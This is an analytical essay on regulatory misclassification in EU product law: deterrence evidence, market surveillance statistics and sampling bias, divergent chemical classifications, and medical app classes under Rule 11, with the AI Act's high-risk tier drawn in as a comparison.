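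Dorothy Thornton, Neil Gunningham and Robert Kagan studied motives for compliance directly in *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior* (2005), a survey of 233 American firms. Of the respondents, 89% could name an enforcement action against another company, and 63% said they had acted on their own compliance after hearing of one. Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan concluded that most of the firms were already complying for other reasons, and that news of a penalty mainly reassured them that compliance was not foolish and reminded them to check their own procedures.

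Evidence on self-reporting also looks fairly encouraging. Michael Toffel and Jodi Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011) found that American firms that voluntarily disclosed environmental violations and promised to police themselves went on to improve their compliance. But their earlier paper, *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), found that firms were more likely to keep such promises when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and less likely when they had poor records. It concluded that self-regulation cannot replace deterrence.

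I would expect these findings to carry over to AI only in part.

A factory with a discharge pipe is easy to find and has usually dealt with the same inspectors for years, whereas a provider that decides its software is not on the high-risk list may be unknown to any authority. The AI Act's authorities have no record of past offenders to help them decide whom to inspect, and no provider has yet read about a competitor being fined for misclassification. Official compliance figures also omit undetected violations, so actual compliance may be lower than the surprisingly high figures suggest.

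### Why some providers choose too high a tier

A careful provider that is unsure how the rules apply may also choose a higher tier than it needs to. Richard Craswell and John Calfee showed in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986) that people who are unsure what the law requires may do more than it requires, as well as less. Suppose the large provider in the table has a different tool, with a 30% chance that an authority would judge it high-risk. If the provider expects a 20% chance of an examination, and the full €90 million fine if it is found wrong, its expected loss from choosing the lower tier is 0.2 × 0.3 × €90 million, or €5.4 million. That is more than the €4.5 million it would save, so it chooses the high-risk tier even though the tool probably does not belong there.

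Over-classification is cheapest for firms that already have a quality system and can use the same procedures for every product. It may also help them sell to cautious customers, and the Act sets no fine for choosing too high a tier in good faith. A start-up would have to build the quality system first, so over-classification is likely to come mostly from established companies.

### Designing around the line

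A provider can also change the product, or its description, to qualify for the lower tier. It has an incentive to do so because a single feature can move the product into the higher tier and make the provider bear that tier's full cost, even if the feature adds little value. If ranking applicants would earn the small provider an extra €300,000 over three years but cost €500,000 in compliance and delay, removing the ranking is more profitable.

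Japan had a rule of this kind for fuel economy, which set easier targets for cars in heavier weight classes. Koichiro Ito and James Sallee estimated in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (2018) that manufacturers had responded by making about a tenth of Japanese vehicles heavier, by 110 kilograms on average. The cars met their targets, but the extra weight worked against the rule's purpose of saving fuel.

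Removing a feature from an AI system is often harmless or even desirable. If hiring software no longer scores applicants, the employer has to read the applications, which is roughly what the legislators wanted. But rewording the sales page, or splitting the product into modules that customers reassemble, leaves the risks unchanged. The Commission's draft guidelines only partly counter these tactics.

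A provider can also legally avoid much of the same cost by launching before 2 December 2027, because the high-risk duties do not apply to systems already on the market until their design changes significantly. The provider then has a reason to put off major redesigns, including ones that would make the system safer.

Several companies interviewed for the European Commission's study said they might not produce regulated AI at all, to avoid the extra cost. *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026) argues that compliance costs and fines could deter American investment. The Commission's study assumed that 10% of AI systems would be high-risk, but acknowledged that the real share would depend partly on how companies reacted to the rules. A small high-risk tier could therefore mean that providers are misclassifying their systems, have removed the risky features, or have stopped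 selling high-risk systems in Europe.

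## What market surveillance figures can and cannot show

National authorities in the EU check roughly 46,000 products a year and often report that a third to a half of them break the rules. These rates don't show how often companies put products in the wrong class, because inspectors mainly target goods they already suspect, count missing paperwork together with dangerous defects, and rarely record whether the class was wrong. The figures are more useful for estimating how likely an inspection is. For most products, the chance is probably too low to deter even the large provider in the earlier example, which would be deterred only if it expected a nearly 2% chance of inspection each year.

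### How authorities choose and count their checks

*Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (European Parliament and Council, 2019) sets the main rules for market surveillance and has applied since July 2021. It requires checks "on an adequate scale" but does not set a number. Authorities must choose what to check according to risk, considering possible hazards, the company's past record, warning signs noticed by customs officers, consumer complaints and press reports.

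An inspector normally starts with documents such as the label, the declaration of conformity and the technical file. If these are not enough, the authority can buy a sample, under a false identity if necessary, and send it to a laboratory. It can also demand access to a product's embedded software if it needs this to judge compliance. Unless the matter is urgent, the company gets at least ten working days to respond before the authority orders a correction, withdrawal or recall.

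Inspecting products that look suspect is a sensible way to find dangerous goods with few staff. But the share of inspected products found faulty then depends heavily on how well inspectors identify suspect ones. An authority that gets better at this will report a higher rate of non-compliance even if the products on the market haven't changed.

The records also do not reliably show which products were misclassified. After an in-depth check, the authority must enter its test reports, any measures it took and any corrective action by the company in a shared EU database, but the regulation does not require it to record whether the class was wrong. If an inspector caught the glove that was sold to paint shops in category I, the record might mention only a solvent leak or a missing certificate, and a researcher would have to read the file to discover the classification error. Authorities also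 do not have to enter quick checks that found no problems, so the database cannot provide a reliable total number of checks for calculating an error rate.

Enforcement also varies significantly between countries, according to an evaluation by the European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, workers and other groups in EU lawmaking. *Good Practice for Market Surveillance* (2025), a guide for the authorities, is meant to give them a common understanding of the procedures.

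### Inspecting 200 products out of 10,000

An example with invented numbers shows how far a published misclassification rate can be from the true one. A market has 10,000 products, and companies have misclassified 500 of them, or 5%. Based on complaints and past offences, the authority suspects 1,000 products. Of these, 300 are misclassified, compared with only 200 of the other 9,000. The authority can afford 200 inspections.

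If the authority picks all 200 products from the suspect group, it should find about 60 that are misclassified. That is 30%, or six times the true rate. Another 40 might be in the right class but lack an address or a signed declaration. The authority would then report that 100 of the 200 products were non-compliant, and a newspaper could write that half the market breaks the rules.

Superficial checks lower the recorded misclassification rate, which offsets the upward bias from selecting products on suspicion. If the inspectors reconsidered the class of only one product in four, they would find about 15 of the 60 errors and record a rate of 7.5%. This is fairly close to the true 5%, but only because two large biases happen to largely cancel out.

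A random sample removes the selection problem, because every product has the same chance of inspection. Among 200 random products, the authority should find about 10 in the wrong class, or 5%. Chance will move the result up or down a little. The usual formula for the 95% margin of error gives

1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 200) ≈ 0.03

or 3 percentage points, so about 95% of such samples would produce a rate between 2% and 8%. To narrow the margin to 1 point, the authority would have to inspect about 1,540 of the 10,000 products.

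Random inspections are unpopular with authorities because they find fewer non-compliant products, 10 instead of 60 in this example. A mixed sample is a good compromise. The authority inspects 100 suspect products and 100 others, and weights each result by its group's share of the market. Suspect products are a tenth of the market, so the estimated non-compliance rate is 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 2.2%, which is again about 5%.

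| How the authority picks 200 products | Wrong classes found, on average | Estimated rate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All from the suspect group | 60 | 30% | Meaningless for the whole market |
| At random | 10 | 5% | ±3.0 points |
| 100 suspect, 100 others, weighted | 32 | 5% | ±2.8 points |

The mixed sample finds three times as many offenders as the random one and is slightly more precise. However, an authority needs a list of the products on sale to draw either sample, and no such list exists for gloves or kettles.

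Even a good random sample gives little information about the measure that matters most for safety, the share of products belonging in the high class that companies declare as high-class. If 1,000 of the 10,000 products belong in the high class, and all 500 errors are high-class products declared low, then companies have declared only half of the high-class products correctly. A random sample of 200 would include about 20 high-class products. The margin of error on that 50% would be about 22 percentage points either way, so the authority could not tell whether the true share was closer to 28% or 72%.

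### The published rates

The best-known EU figures date from December 2017, when the European Commission proposed what became the current regulation as part of its "goods package". The Commission reported that 32% of inspected toys, 40% of personal protective equipment, 47% of construction products and 58% of electronics failed to meet requirements on safety or consumer information. A glove that leaks acid and one with incomplete instructions would both count towards the 40%.

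These percentages cover only the products that authorities inspected, which they did not choose at random. The European Commission nevertheless opened its impact assessment by citing an "increasing number of illegal and non-compliant products" on the market. The percentages cannot establish an increase, since better targeting would also raise them. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews such documents internally, had already seen a draft of the accompanying evaluation in April 2017. It praised the effort to collect evidence but told the Commission to be clear about what the evidence could show.

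Later reviews did not produce better figures. The European Commission's *Evaluation of the New Legislative Framework* (2022) covered the general framework for product law but not market surveillance. The Commission's *New Legislative Framework for Products* notes that the market surveillance provisions had already been reviewed, which is apparently why the evaluation left them out. A European Commission report (2025) on Regulation 2019/1020 deals only with Article 4, which requires certain products to have a responsible company inside the EU, and its data end in 2023. Ashton's *European product act* (2026) points out that the Commission planned a full evaluation of the regulation for the last quarter of 2026, after the date it had set for proposing a new regulation.

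Between April and June 2025, customs and market surveillance authorities checked toys and small electronic devices offered on four large online marketplaces. Ashton reports that 55% of the products were non-compliant and that laboratory tests found 84% to be dangerous. A dangerous product is also non-compliant, so the two percentages cannot describe the same set of products. The 84% presumably refers to a smaller group that inspectors sent to the laboratory because it already looked suspect. The authorities had also chosen these goods because they expected problems, so neither percentage applies to toys and electronics in general.

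The rate can reach 100% if the target is narrow enough. According to an industry statement published by EUbusiness around 2018, a Swedish check of certain electrical products from a single platform, such as phone chargers, found that all of them were dangerous. This was a good reason to act against the platform's sellers, but not evidence about phone chargers sold elsewhere.

Other rates measure missing information rather than physical defects. *EU spotlights progress in product safety rules, but 42% listings fall short* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that authorities checked nearly 1,700 online listings for childcare and gym products on 35 marketplaces, and 42% lacked required information, such as the name or contact details of a responsible person in the EU. A pram with no defects would fail this check if its listing left out an address. In a similar exercise in 2025, 52% of listings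 gave the required manufacturer details, but the share was 65% on the very large platforms, so the result also depends on which platforms inspectors check.

Counts of dangerous products are no easier to interpret. In 2025, authorities sent 4,671 alerts through Safety Gate, the EU's warning system for dangerous non-food products. That was 13% more than in 2024 and 121% more than in 2022. The market may have become more dangerous, but authorities may also have searched harder. According to an EUbusiness article on the 2017 alerts, a country's count cannot be directly linked to the safety of its products, because countries with more inspectors, larger markets and more imports generally find more unsafe goods.

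### The chance of an inspection

In 2024, authorities checked 102 products per million inhabitants, up from 82 in 2023, according to Ashton. With an EU population of about 450 million, that comes to roughly 46,000 checks a year. Nobody knows how many different products are on sale, so estimating the chance that an authority checks a particular one requires assumptions. For the table, these are that each check covers a different product and that authorities spread their checks evenly.

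| Different products on sale in the EU | Chance of a check per year |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 4.6% |
| 10 million | 0.46% |
| 100 million | 0.046% |

In the earlier example, fines and lost sales would deter the small provider only if it expected at least about a 21% chance of being examined each year. Authorities could reach that rate only if the EU market had no more than about 220,000 different products. For the large provider, whose break-even chance is 1.7% a year, the limit would be about 2.7 million. The market very probably has more products than that, given how many items the big online marketplaces offer, so authorities seem unlikely to reach even the lower rate by spreading their checks evenly.

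Authorities do not spread inspections evenly. A company with a bad record, or one whose competitors complain, is much more likely to be inspected than the table suggests, and an obscure company is less likely. Ashton reports that Orgalim, an association of European technology industries, says authorities currently concentrate on consumer products. If so, products sold to businesses, such as recruitment software, are less likely to be inspected.

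A check also may not examine whether the company chose the right class. Confirming that a product has an address and a signed declaration, for example, would not reveal a misclassification. The authorities do not report how many checks go further, so the chance of a check that could expose a misclassification must be lower than the table indicates, by an unknown amount.

Customs checks are rarer still when measured per import. Officers checked 203 of every million imports in 2022, 124 in 2023 and 82 in 2024, or about one in 12,000. The rate fell by 60% because deliveries of low-value parcels to the EU grew from 1.4 billion in 2022 to 4.6 billion in 2024. If these parcels made up nearly all imports, the number of checks rose by about a third over the same period.

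Customs officers are more likely to inspect a popular product at least once than these rates suggest, because it arrives in many parcels. If a product enters the EU in 10,000 separate parcels and officers pick parcels at random, they have about a 56% chance of opening at least one. AI software delivered over the internet does not pass through customs, so its provider does not face this risk.

EU-wide totals are harder to find for inspectors than for checks, but the European Economic and Social Committee concluded that many authorities have too little money and staff to carry out enough inspections for the size of the market. In its 2026 report on the single market, the Commission similarly called market surveillance "insufficient".

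### Plans to change the system

The planned European Product Act would also change market surveillance, mainly in response to the large number of imported parcels. A September draft would charge a fee on imported products and give customs officers digital tools to spot those that break the rules (Kroet, 2026, *EU Product Act would levy fee on imported parcels*). The draft also included liability for online marketplaces and centralised enforcement (Euronews, 2026, *EU Commission eyes import overhaul to crack down on illegal products*). The Commission had scheduled the release for 6 October.

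A fee could pay for more checks, and a central authority could make national practice more uniform. Neither would produce a trustworthy error rate unless some of the checks were random and inspectors recorded each product's class. Two proposals from outside the Commission address the problem somewhat more directly. Orgalim wants minimum criteria for checks, to increase their number, and an EU market surveillance authority. The European Economic and Social Committee recommends a European observatory on non-compliant products. An observatory could collect comparable data from every country, including on checks that found nothing, but it would still depend on what inspectors record.

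### Companies that classify the same chemical differently

Researchers can also look for classification errors without inspecting anything, by comparing how different companies classify the same item. This is possible for chemicals because many companies sell the same substance, and each must classify its hazards itself unless the EU has set a "harmonised" classification that every supplier must use. *The Classification and Labelling Inventory*, from Ireland's Health and Safety Authority (HSA), explains that manufacturers and importers must notify their classifications to the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), which publishes them in an inventory.

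Textination's *ECHA launches revamped Classification and Labelling Inventory* (2025) puts the inventory at around 350,000 substances and seven million classifications from companies, an average of 20 per substance. Many of those 20 are identical, so the average doesn't measure disagreement, but disagreement appears to be common. *Classification and Labelling Inventory (C&L)*, by DGUV, the umbrella body for German accident insurers, says that most substances in the inventory now have numerous different classifications. In slides, ECHA (2013) expected the classifications for each substance to converge over time on one or a few entries. It had just opened an online forum where companies could settle their differences, and it used the level of divergence to help decide which substances needed official attention. DGUV's description suggests that convergence has been slow at best.

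When companies classify the same product differently, their disagreement can establish a minimum error rate. In a hypothetical case, 100 companies notify a regulator of how they classify the same solvent. Twenty say that it causes severe burns, 70 that it irritates the skin and 10 that it poses no danger to skin. If they all sell exactly the same substance, only one of these answers can be right. At most 70 companies can therefore be right, and at least 30 must be wrong.

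The total could be much higher, though, and the direction of the errors depends entirely on which answer is correct:

| Correct answer | Companies that classified too low | Companies that classified too high |
|---|---|---|
| Severe burns | 80 | 0 |
| Skin irritation | 10 | 20 |
| No danger to skin | 0 | 90 |

The same notifications could therefore be evidence of widespread under-classification or of excessive caution. To find out which, someone would have to test the solvent or examine the existing test data.

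Even the minimum of 30 holds only if the companies sell the same thing. HSA's *C&L Inventory* explains that different compositions or impurities can justify different classifications. A solvent with a toxic impurity may need a stricter class than a purer version sold under the same name. The same page says that ECHA groups notifications automatically, without manual checks, so a typing error can show up as a separate classification. Companies may also disagree about the rules, and HSA's *Notification to the C&L Inventory* acknowledges that they may reach different results from the same criteria.

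Agreement between companies is weaker evidence than it looks, because they can copy each other. Under REACH, the EU law on registering chemicals, several companies can submit a joint dossier, so one person's judgement may appear in the inventory under many companies' names. The Irish authority also encourages companies to use the inventory to reach agreement. This should reduce divergence, but companies may still agree on the wrong class, especially if a milder one makes the product easier to sell.

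Since July 2026 the inventory has included the names of the notifying companies, according to Landbell Group's *Classification & Labelling and eChemPortal* (2026). Authorities expect this to help companies agree on classifications. Researchers could also use the names to look for companies that repeatedly choose a milder class than their competitors. A company that does this across dozens of substances is less likely to have an innocent explanation such as an unusual impurity.

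Harmonised classifications allow a stricter test because the correct classification is already known. In an ECHA inspection project discussed in the commentary *Is industry really classifying and labelling hazardous mixtures incorrectly*, suppliers had not applied the required harmonised classification and labelling for 9% of the substances checked. This is closer to a true error rate than the general product figures, but it covers only substances that inspectors chose to check and may not apply to other chemicals. EU Transition Pathways' *ECHA launches revamped Classification and Labelling Inventory* reports just over 4,400 harmonised classifications, so most of the 350,000 substances have no official classification to check against.

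The same project is a rare case in which inspectors separated wrong classes from other faults. The headline fault rate for hazardous mixtures was 44%, but only 17% were classified incorrectly. Using the headline rate as the error rate for classification would therefore overstate it by a factor of more than two. The questionnaire did not cover whether the class was too high or too low, so some of the 17% may have carried warnings about hazards they did not pose.

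An AI system normally has only one provider, so authorities can't compare different providers' classifications of the same system. The closest substitute is to compare rival tools with the same stated use. If one company registers its searchable CV database as exempt from the AI Act's high-risk tier and another registers a similar one as high-risk, an authority has a good reason to examine both. It would still have to try the software, because a difference in how the two tools rank their results could justify the different tiers.

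## Medical devices: software whose makers chose its class

The maker of a health app, like the provider of a hiring tool, largely determines the product's legal status by stating what it is for. Two studies of apps available in the Netherlands found that most of the apps the researchers considered medical devices had no CE marking. This points mainly to scoping errors, in which makers treat a medical device as if it were not one. There is much less evidence about makers who accept that the law applies but choose too low a class. The best-documented case is a German skin app, and specialists disagree about whether it was misclassified.

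### What separates class I from the rest

EU law has four classes of medical device. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) summarises them roughly as follows:

| Class | Risk | Who assesses conformity |
|---|---|---|
| I | Low | The manufacturer alone |
| IIa | Medium | A notified body takes part |
| IIb | Increased | A notified body takes part |
| III | High | A notified body takes part |

Manufacturers must meet the same general safety and performance requirements in every class, but a class I manufacturer may declare on its own that it meets them, because legislators consider the risk low. Moving from class I to IIa brings in an external assessor, the notified body, for the first time. Moving from IIa to IIb mostly means that the notified body samples the technical files more often and the manufacturer reports more often. A manufacturer therefore gains most from choosing the lower class at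 the boundary between I and IIa.

Until 2021, a 1993 directive set the classes using physical features such as whether a device enters the body or needs a power supply, and how long the patient uses it. Software scores low on most of these, and most medical apps in Germany were in class I, according to the law firm CMS's *Digital health apps and telemedicine in Germany*.

The Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which has applied since May 2021, added a rule specifically for software. Rule 11 looks at what could go wrong if someone acts on the software's output:

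- Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa.
- It moves to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery.
- It moves to class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration.
- Software that monitors bodily processes is in class IIa, or in IIb if it tracks vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger.
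- All other software is in class I.

### How far Rule 11 moved the boundary

The best estimate of the effect comes from *Apps under the medical devices legislation* (van Drongelen, de Bruijn and colleagues, 2019), a report from the Dutch public health institute RIVM. The researchers identified 56 apps they considered medical devices and classified each one under both the old directive and the new regulation.

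| Class under the old directive | Apps | Same class under the regulation | Higher class under the regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 33 | 9 | 24 |
| IIa | 16 | 14 | 2 |
| IIb | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| III | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The number of apps that needed a notified body rose from 23 (41%) to 47 (84%). Judging by the totals, 21 of the 24 apps that left class I moved to class IIa, two to IIb and one to III.

Some of these moves are easy to defend. One class I app calculated the dose of a blood-thinning drug from a clotting measurement, and the researchers put it in IIb under the new rule. The app that moved from I to III calculated a score that predicts whether patients with chronic liver disease will die within three months. Doctors use that score to decide who gets a donor organ first. Under the old directive, the app's maker could have put it on sale without anyone outside the company examining it.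 Other moves are more debatable, such as moving an app that estimates the ten-year risk of a heart attack from cholesterol levels to IIa.

The researchers assigned these classes themselves and did not compare them with the classes the makers had declared, so the table measures how much the rule changed, not how often makers misclassified their products. It does show how a correct classification can become incorrect without any change to the product. A maker that correctly declared its app class I in 2018 and never reviewed that classification could be selling an under-classified device once the new rule applied to it.

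The researchers themselves appear to have misclassified a contraception app. They put it in class III under both laws, citing a special rule for contraceptives, but that rule reserves class III for contraceptives that are implanted or stay in the body for a long time. EU guidance puts contraception apps in class IIb, according to COCIR's *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* (2026), a position paper from a trade association for medical imaging and health software. A second assessor had checked every classification in the Dutch study, which suggests that even two specialists at a public institute can choose the wrong class, and that a start-up can too.

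### Apps with no visible marking

The same Dutch study gives the first measure of scoping errors. Between November 2017 and February 2018, van Drongelen and colleagues collected 271 health apps from the Google and Apple stores and three Dutch websites. They stopped at roughly the number they had planned for an exploratory study, so the apps were not a random sample of the market. One assessor decided from public descriptions whether each app was a medical device, a second checked the decision, and they took the unresolved cases to the Dutch inspectorate.

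They judged 56 of the apps (21%) to be medical devices. For 36 of these (64%), they found no CE marking on the website, in the pictures or, if they could open the app, inside it.

The true share without a marking could be lower. The assessors could not inspect 13 of the apps whose status was in question, because the app cost money or needed a login, the download failed, or the website had disappeared. Even if all 13 carried a marking, 23 of the 56 apps (41%) would still have lacked one. Some makers may also have built their apps for another market, since online stores can be accessed from Europe regardless of the intended market. One app had a disclaimer making users outside the United States responsible for compliance.

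The researchers could also have been wrong about which apps were devices. They were still unsure about nine apps when they wrote to the makers, and left these out. They contacted 16 makers, and only three replied. One objected that its heart rate monitor was not a device, and the researchers agreed after reading other descriptions of the same app. They had kept only one of its several listings, the only one that suggested a medical use. Another maker was still getting its marking. The third had used official decision trees and consulted a lawyer before marking its app, which the researchers did not consider a device.

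Makers made the opposite mistake, marking an app that was not a device, much less often. Of the 215 apps that the researchers considered non-devices, only four, or about 2%, carried a CE marking. If makers had failed to mark real devices at the same rate, only about one of the 56 would have lacked a marking. Hidden markings cannot explain a gap that large. Some makers may have been avoiding the cost of compliance, but ignorance of the medical device rules would also leave devices unmarked. The Dutch health ministry commissioned the study partly because it had noticed that not all developers knew the requirements.

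### One marked drug calculator out of 74

*CE Accreditation and Barriers to CE Marking of Pediatric Drug Calculators* (Koldeweij, 2021) found a much higher rate of missing CE markings in a narrower group of apps, which clinicians use to calculate drug doses or infusion rates for children, usually from the child's weight. An overdose can be fatal, so these apps are a good test of whether makers recognise an obviously medical purpose.

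Koldeweij searched the two main app stores in April 2020 and screened 632 apps, of which 74 qualified. Only one, a British app for newborns called Neomate, was CE-marked. Thirteen of the 74 had more than 100,000 downloads each.

Only 18 of the 74 apps came from the European Economic Area or the United Kingdom, which still followed EU rules at the time. Developers elsewhere may never have thought about European law, so the figure for all 74 is weak evidence of how European companies behave. But Neomate was the only marked app among those 18 as well. Even without the 14 apps that only calculate infusion rates or dilutions, which one developer considered too simple to be devices, at most one of the remaining 60 was marked.

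The search may have missed a few markings. Koldeweij looked at store pages, websites, the apps that were free to download and the British register of devices, and then asked the developers. Only 20 of the 59 developers replied, none of them had a marked app, and only three were based in the European Economic Area. Their answers are still the best available evidence of why makers get the scope wrong:

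| Answer | Developers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| The app is not a medical device | 8 |
| Did not know about the European rules | 3 |
| Did not intend the app for Europe | 3 |
| Knew that the app was a class I device but had not marked it | 2 |
| Tried to get a marking and failed | 2 |

Some developers gave more than one answer and five gave no reason, so the rows are not separate groups.

Of the eight developers who denied that their apps were devices, some called the app a reference work or a teaching tool, and many of the user licences carried the same disclaimer. One compared it to a book. Another said that a calculation simple enough for the user to repeat could not make an app a device, and a third thought it was enough to show the formula. Koldeweij rejected all of these arguments, because an app that transforms data to guide an individual patient's treatment is a device however simple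 the arithmetic. The arguments look like motivated readings of the law, though some may be sincere, since many of the developers were clinicians who had written an app as a hobby or for their own use and may have thought of it as a better notebook.

One of the two developers who knew their apps were class I devices had tried to comply. The developer asked the national authority, which confirmed the class, and then asked a national healthcare institution for help with the marking. The institution refused because of the cost and the legal liability. A fine might have made the developer withdraw the app, but it would not have helped cover the cost of the paperwork.

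Both studies took place under the old directive, when calculators like these were in class I and their makers could have marked them without a notified body. The fee and waiting time for an outside assessor therefore cannot explain most of the missing markings. Many makers did not choose a class at all.

App stores did not reliably fill the gap. Apple's guidelines required drug calculators to come from an approved kind of organisation, such as a hospital or drug company, or to have a regulator's approval, while Google's had no such clause. Koldeweij found 66 of the calculators on Google's store and 28 on Apple's, which may partly reflect this difference. Several developers took a store's acceptance as a sign that their app was fine.

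### Skin apps and the limits of official guidance

A small difference in function can determine whether a skin app is a medical device. Skin apps made up 13% of the apps in the Dutch study, or about 36, but only about six of them counted as devices. Most of the others stored photographs so that users could see whether a mole had changed. An app that assesses the same photograph and warns the user to see a doctor is a device, because it acts on the data instead of just storing it.

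Official guidance did not always agree on whether an app was a medical device. One app photographed possible skin tumours through a lens that clips onto a phone. The lens was a CE-marked medical device, which could make the app an accessory and bring it under the same law. Van Drongelen and colleagues tried three published decision trees on such cases. The European Commission's tree and the Dutch tree both led to "not a device" because the app only stored images. Only the British tree included a step for accessories. A conscientious maker could therefore have made a scoping error by following the Commission's tree.

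In a letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, the responsible minister passed on the institute's conclusion that makers needed clear guidelines. Such guidelines would help makers who look for them, but would do less for the three calculator developers who did not know the rules existed.

### The German dermatology case

Dermanostic is a German app that lets patients photograph a skin problem, answer questions about their medical history and exchange messages with a dermatologist. The manufacturer had declared it a class I device. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's *Telemedicine software under scrutiny*, a competitor contested that classification, and the dispute went to court in Hamburg.

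The competitor asked for an interim order to keep the app off the market until it had a certificate for class IIa or higher. On 10 January 2024 the regional court decided that the app did not belong in class IIa or above (Taylor Wessing, 2024). On 20 June the higher regional court reversed that decision. It applied Rule 11 to the manufacturer's statement of purpose, which began with the "asynchronous examination of skin changes". The manufacturer's side argued that the technology served communication, not diagnosis, but the court rejected this, according to DocCheck, a German website for health professionals.

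The company's own choice of the word "examination" probably mattered, because an examination sounds like something a doctor does to reach a diagnosis. A modified version of the app later escaped the ban, according to Medtech Insight's *Modified Dermatology App Now Escapes Ban As German Court Cases Continue*.

Critics of the ruling think the court misread the law. Spitzenverband Digitale Gesundheitsversorgung's *OLG Hamburg Entscheidung über asynchrone Telemedizin birgt Herausforderungen für die Digitalisierung* (2024), a statement from the German digital health industry, objected that such software collects no data of its own and only forwards patients' data in a structured form. The consultancy OpenRegulatory went further in *No, Telemedicine Software Is Not Class IIa Under The MDR*. It cited EU guidance that lists telemedicine systems as communication systems, which are not medical devices,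 and complained that neither the court nor the defendant had mentioned this guidance.

So there were three serious answers for one app: class I, class IIa or higher, and not a device at all. The trade body and the consultancy both have reasons to prefer light rules, but they could rely on real guidance, and judges at two levels disagreed. The case is therefore weak evidence that manufacturers cheat and better evidence that competent people can't agree on where Rule 11 applies. If they can't, nobody can calculate a reliable error rate for software near the boundary.

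The challenge to the app's class came from a rival, which used competition law. No inspector had stopped the app first. OpenRegulatory, a consultancy, claims that Hamburg was known as a place where a company could still market class I software, whereas this was probably impossible in Berlin. It speculates that Hamburg's authority was short of staff or expertise, but gives no figures to support its impression. If it is right, two companies could sell near-identical software in different classes because their offices are in different cities.

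Even within the Dutch sample, makers of similar apps made different choices. Two makers put a CE marking on apps that only displayed readings from other instruments and passed them on to a clinician, though the researchers did not consider these apps devices. But makers of drug calculators that perform real computations described them as books.

### A head start for early declarations

Legislators rewarded companies that declared early by giving existing class I software a long transition period. A manufacturer that had signed a class I declaration before 26 May 2021 could keep selling its app without a certificate from a notified body, even after Rule 11 moved the app to a higher class. The concession originally ran until May 2024. A 2023 amendment extended it to the end of 2028 for manufacturers that applied to a notified body by May 2024 and did not significantly change the app's design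 or purpose.

Two companies might have had identical apps that belonged in class IIa under the new rule. If one signed its declaration on 20 May 2021, it could sell its app for more than seven years before it needed a certificate. If the other was not ready until 1 June, it needed a certificate before its first sale. Any company with a nearly finished product therefore had a strong reason to declare it that spring.

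Medtech Insight's *Dermanostic* mentions speculation that the timing of the app's class I status contributed to the company's trouble. The Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026) explains that legislators extended the transition periods several times to deal with shortages, after manufacturers had withdrawn critical devices from the market. The extensions were meant to keep hospitals supplied, but software makers also benefited.

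Like the AI Act's exception for systems already on the market in December 2027, the concession discourages significant changes, including ones that would make the software safer. It also makes class I figures hard to interpret, because the class I apps in a register today include some that are low-risk, some that are lawfully using the transition period and some whose makers chose the wrong class. Only the last group consists of errors, and the class alone does not show which apps belong to it. The AI Act's exception will similarly mix compliant and non-compliant systems.

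### Does Rule 11 put software too high?

Manufacturers complain that Rule 11 sends too much harmless software to notified bodies. COCIR says the current rule leaves very little room for class I and makes the EU less attractive for new software. One speaker at a conference covered by the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS) said that the vast majority of medical device software on the market was now in class IIa or above. The researchers at the Dutch institute had already warned that a strict reading of Rule 11 could cover nearly all measuring devices, because clinicians often use measurements to make decisions.

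The higher class is expensive partly because notified bodies are scarce. *MDR and IVDR revision should mean much-needed simplification* (Gemmell, 2026) describes backlogs, unpredictable delays, high compliance costs and interpretations that vary between countries. These complaints concern all medical devices, and software may do better or worse. The certification company BSI charges €2,390 a day, so every ten days of assessment would add about €24,000. A large manufacturer can afford that, but according to the European Commission, about 90% of the companies in the industry are small or medium-sized, and most of those have fewer than 50 employees.

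Apps also change more often than most devices. A new feature can turn an ordinary app into a medical device, or move a device to a higher class, and the maker then has to complete the assessment before releasing the update.

The best answer to the industry's complaints is the list of apps that the old rules left in class I. A wrong dose of a blood thinner can kill a patient, and a wrong mortality score can deprive someone of a liver transplant. It is hard to see why the company that wrote the software should be the only one to examine it. TÜV-Verband, which represents testing companies, warned in December 2026 that fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members sell such checks, so its warning deserves about as much caution as the manufacturers' complaints. Notified bodies also make serious mistakes, as the scandal over fraudulent breast implants showed.

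The two sides are partly talking about different software. Rule 11 probably over-classifies some simple tools, such as risk calculators that reproduce a published formula, but it also corrected some dangerous under-classification. The Dutch table doesn't show which effect is larger, because it counts how many apps changed class, not how many of those changes were justified.

In June 2025, the group that coordinates national authorities tried to clarify the boundary by revising the EU's guidance on software. The new version puts more emphasis on a clearly defined intended purpose, covers products built from separate modules in more detail, and adds an example of class I software. But ten months later, COCIR still described the rule as full of ambiguities.

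### The proposed new rule

On 16 December 2025 the European Commission proposed to revise the medical device rules, including Rule 11. RAPS reported that a Commission official told a conference the aim was to match software's class to its clinical risk and to avoid higher classes where the effect on patients is limited.

The new text makes class I the default, with exceptions that depend on how serious the patient's situation is and whether the software "informs" or "drives" clinical management. Roughly, software informs by laying out options and drives by steering the next step. COCIR suggests replacing this distinction with a test of whether a healthcare professional oversees the output. The table simplifies both versions.

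| Patient's situation | Commission's proposal | COCIR, no professional oversight | COCIR, with oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III, or IIb if the software drives care, or IIa if it informs care | III | IIa |
| Serious | IIb, or IIa if the software drives or informs care | IIb | IIa |
| Not serious | IIa | I | I |

The Commission's column has no class I. Every situation is critical, serious or not serious, and the exceptions cover all three, so the default appears to apply to nothing. COCIR makes this objection, which seems correct on a plain reading. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* likewise concludes that almost all medical device software would remain in at least class IIa. The Commission official admitted that it is hard to "take a matrix and try to turn it into words", and part of the matrix may have been left out by accident.

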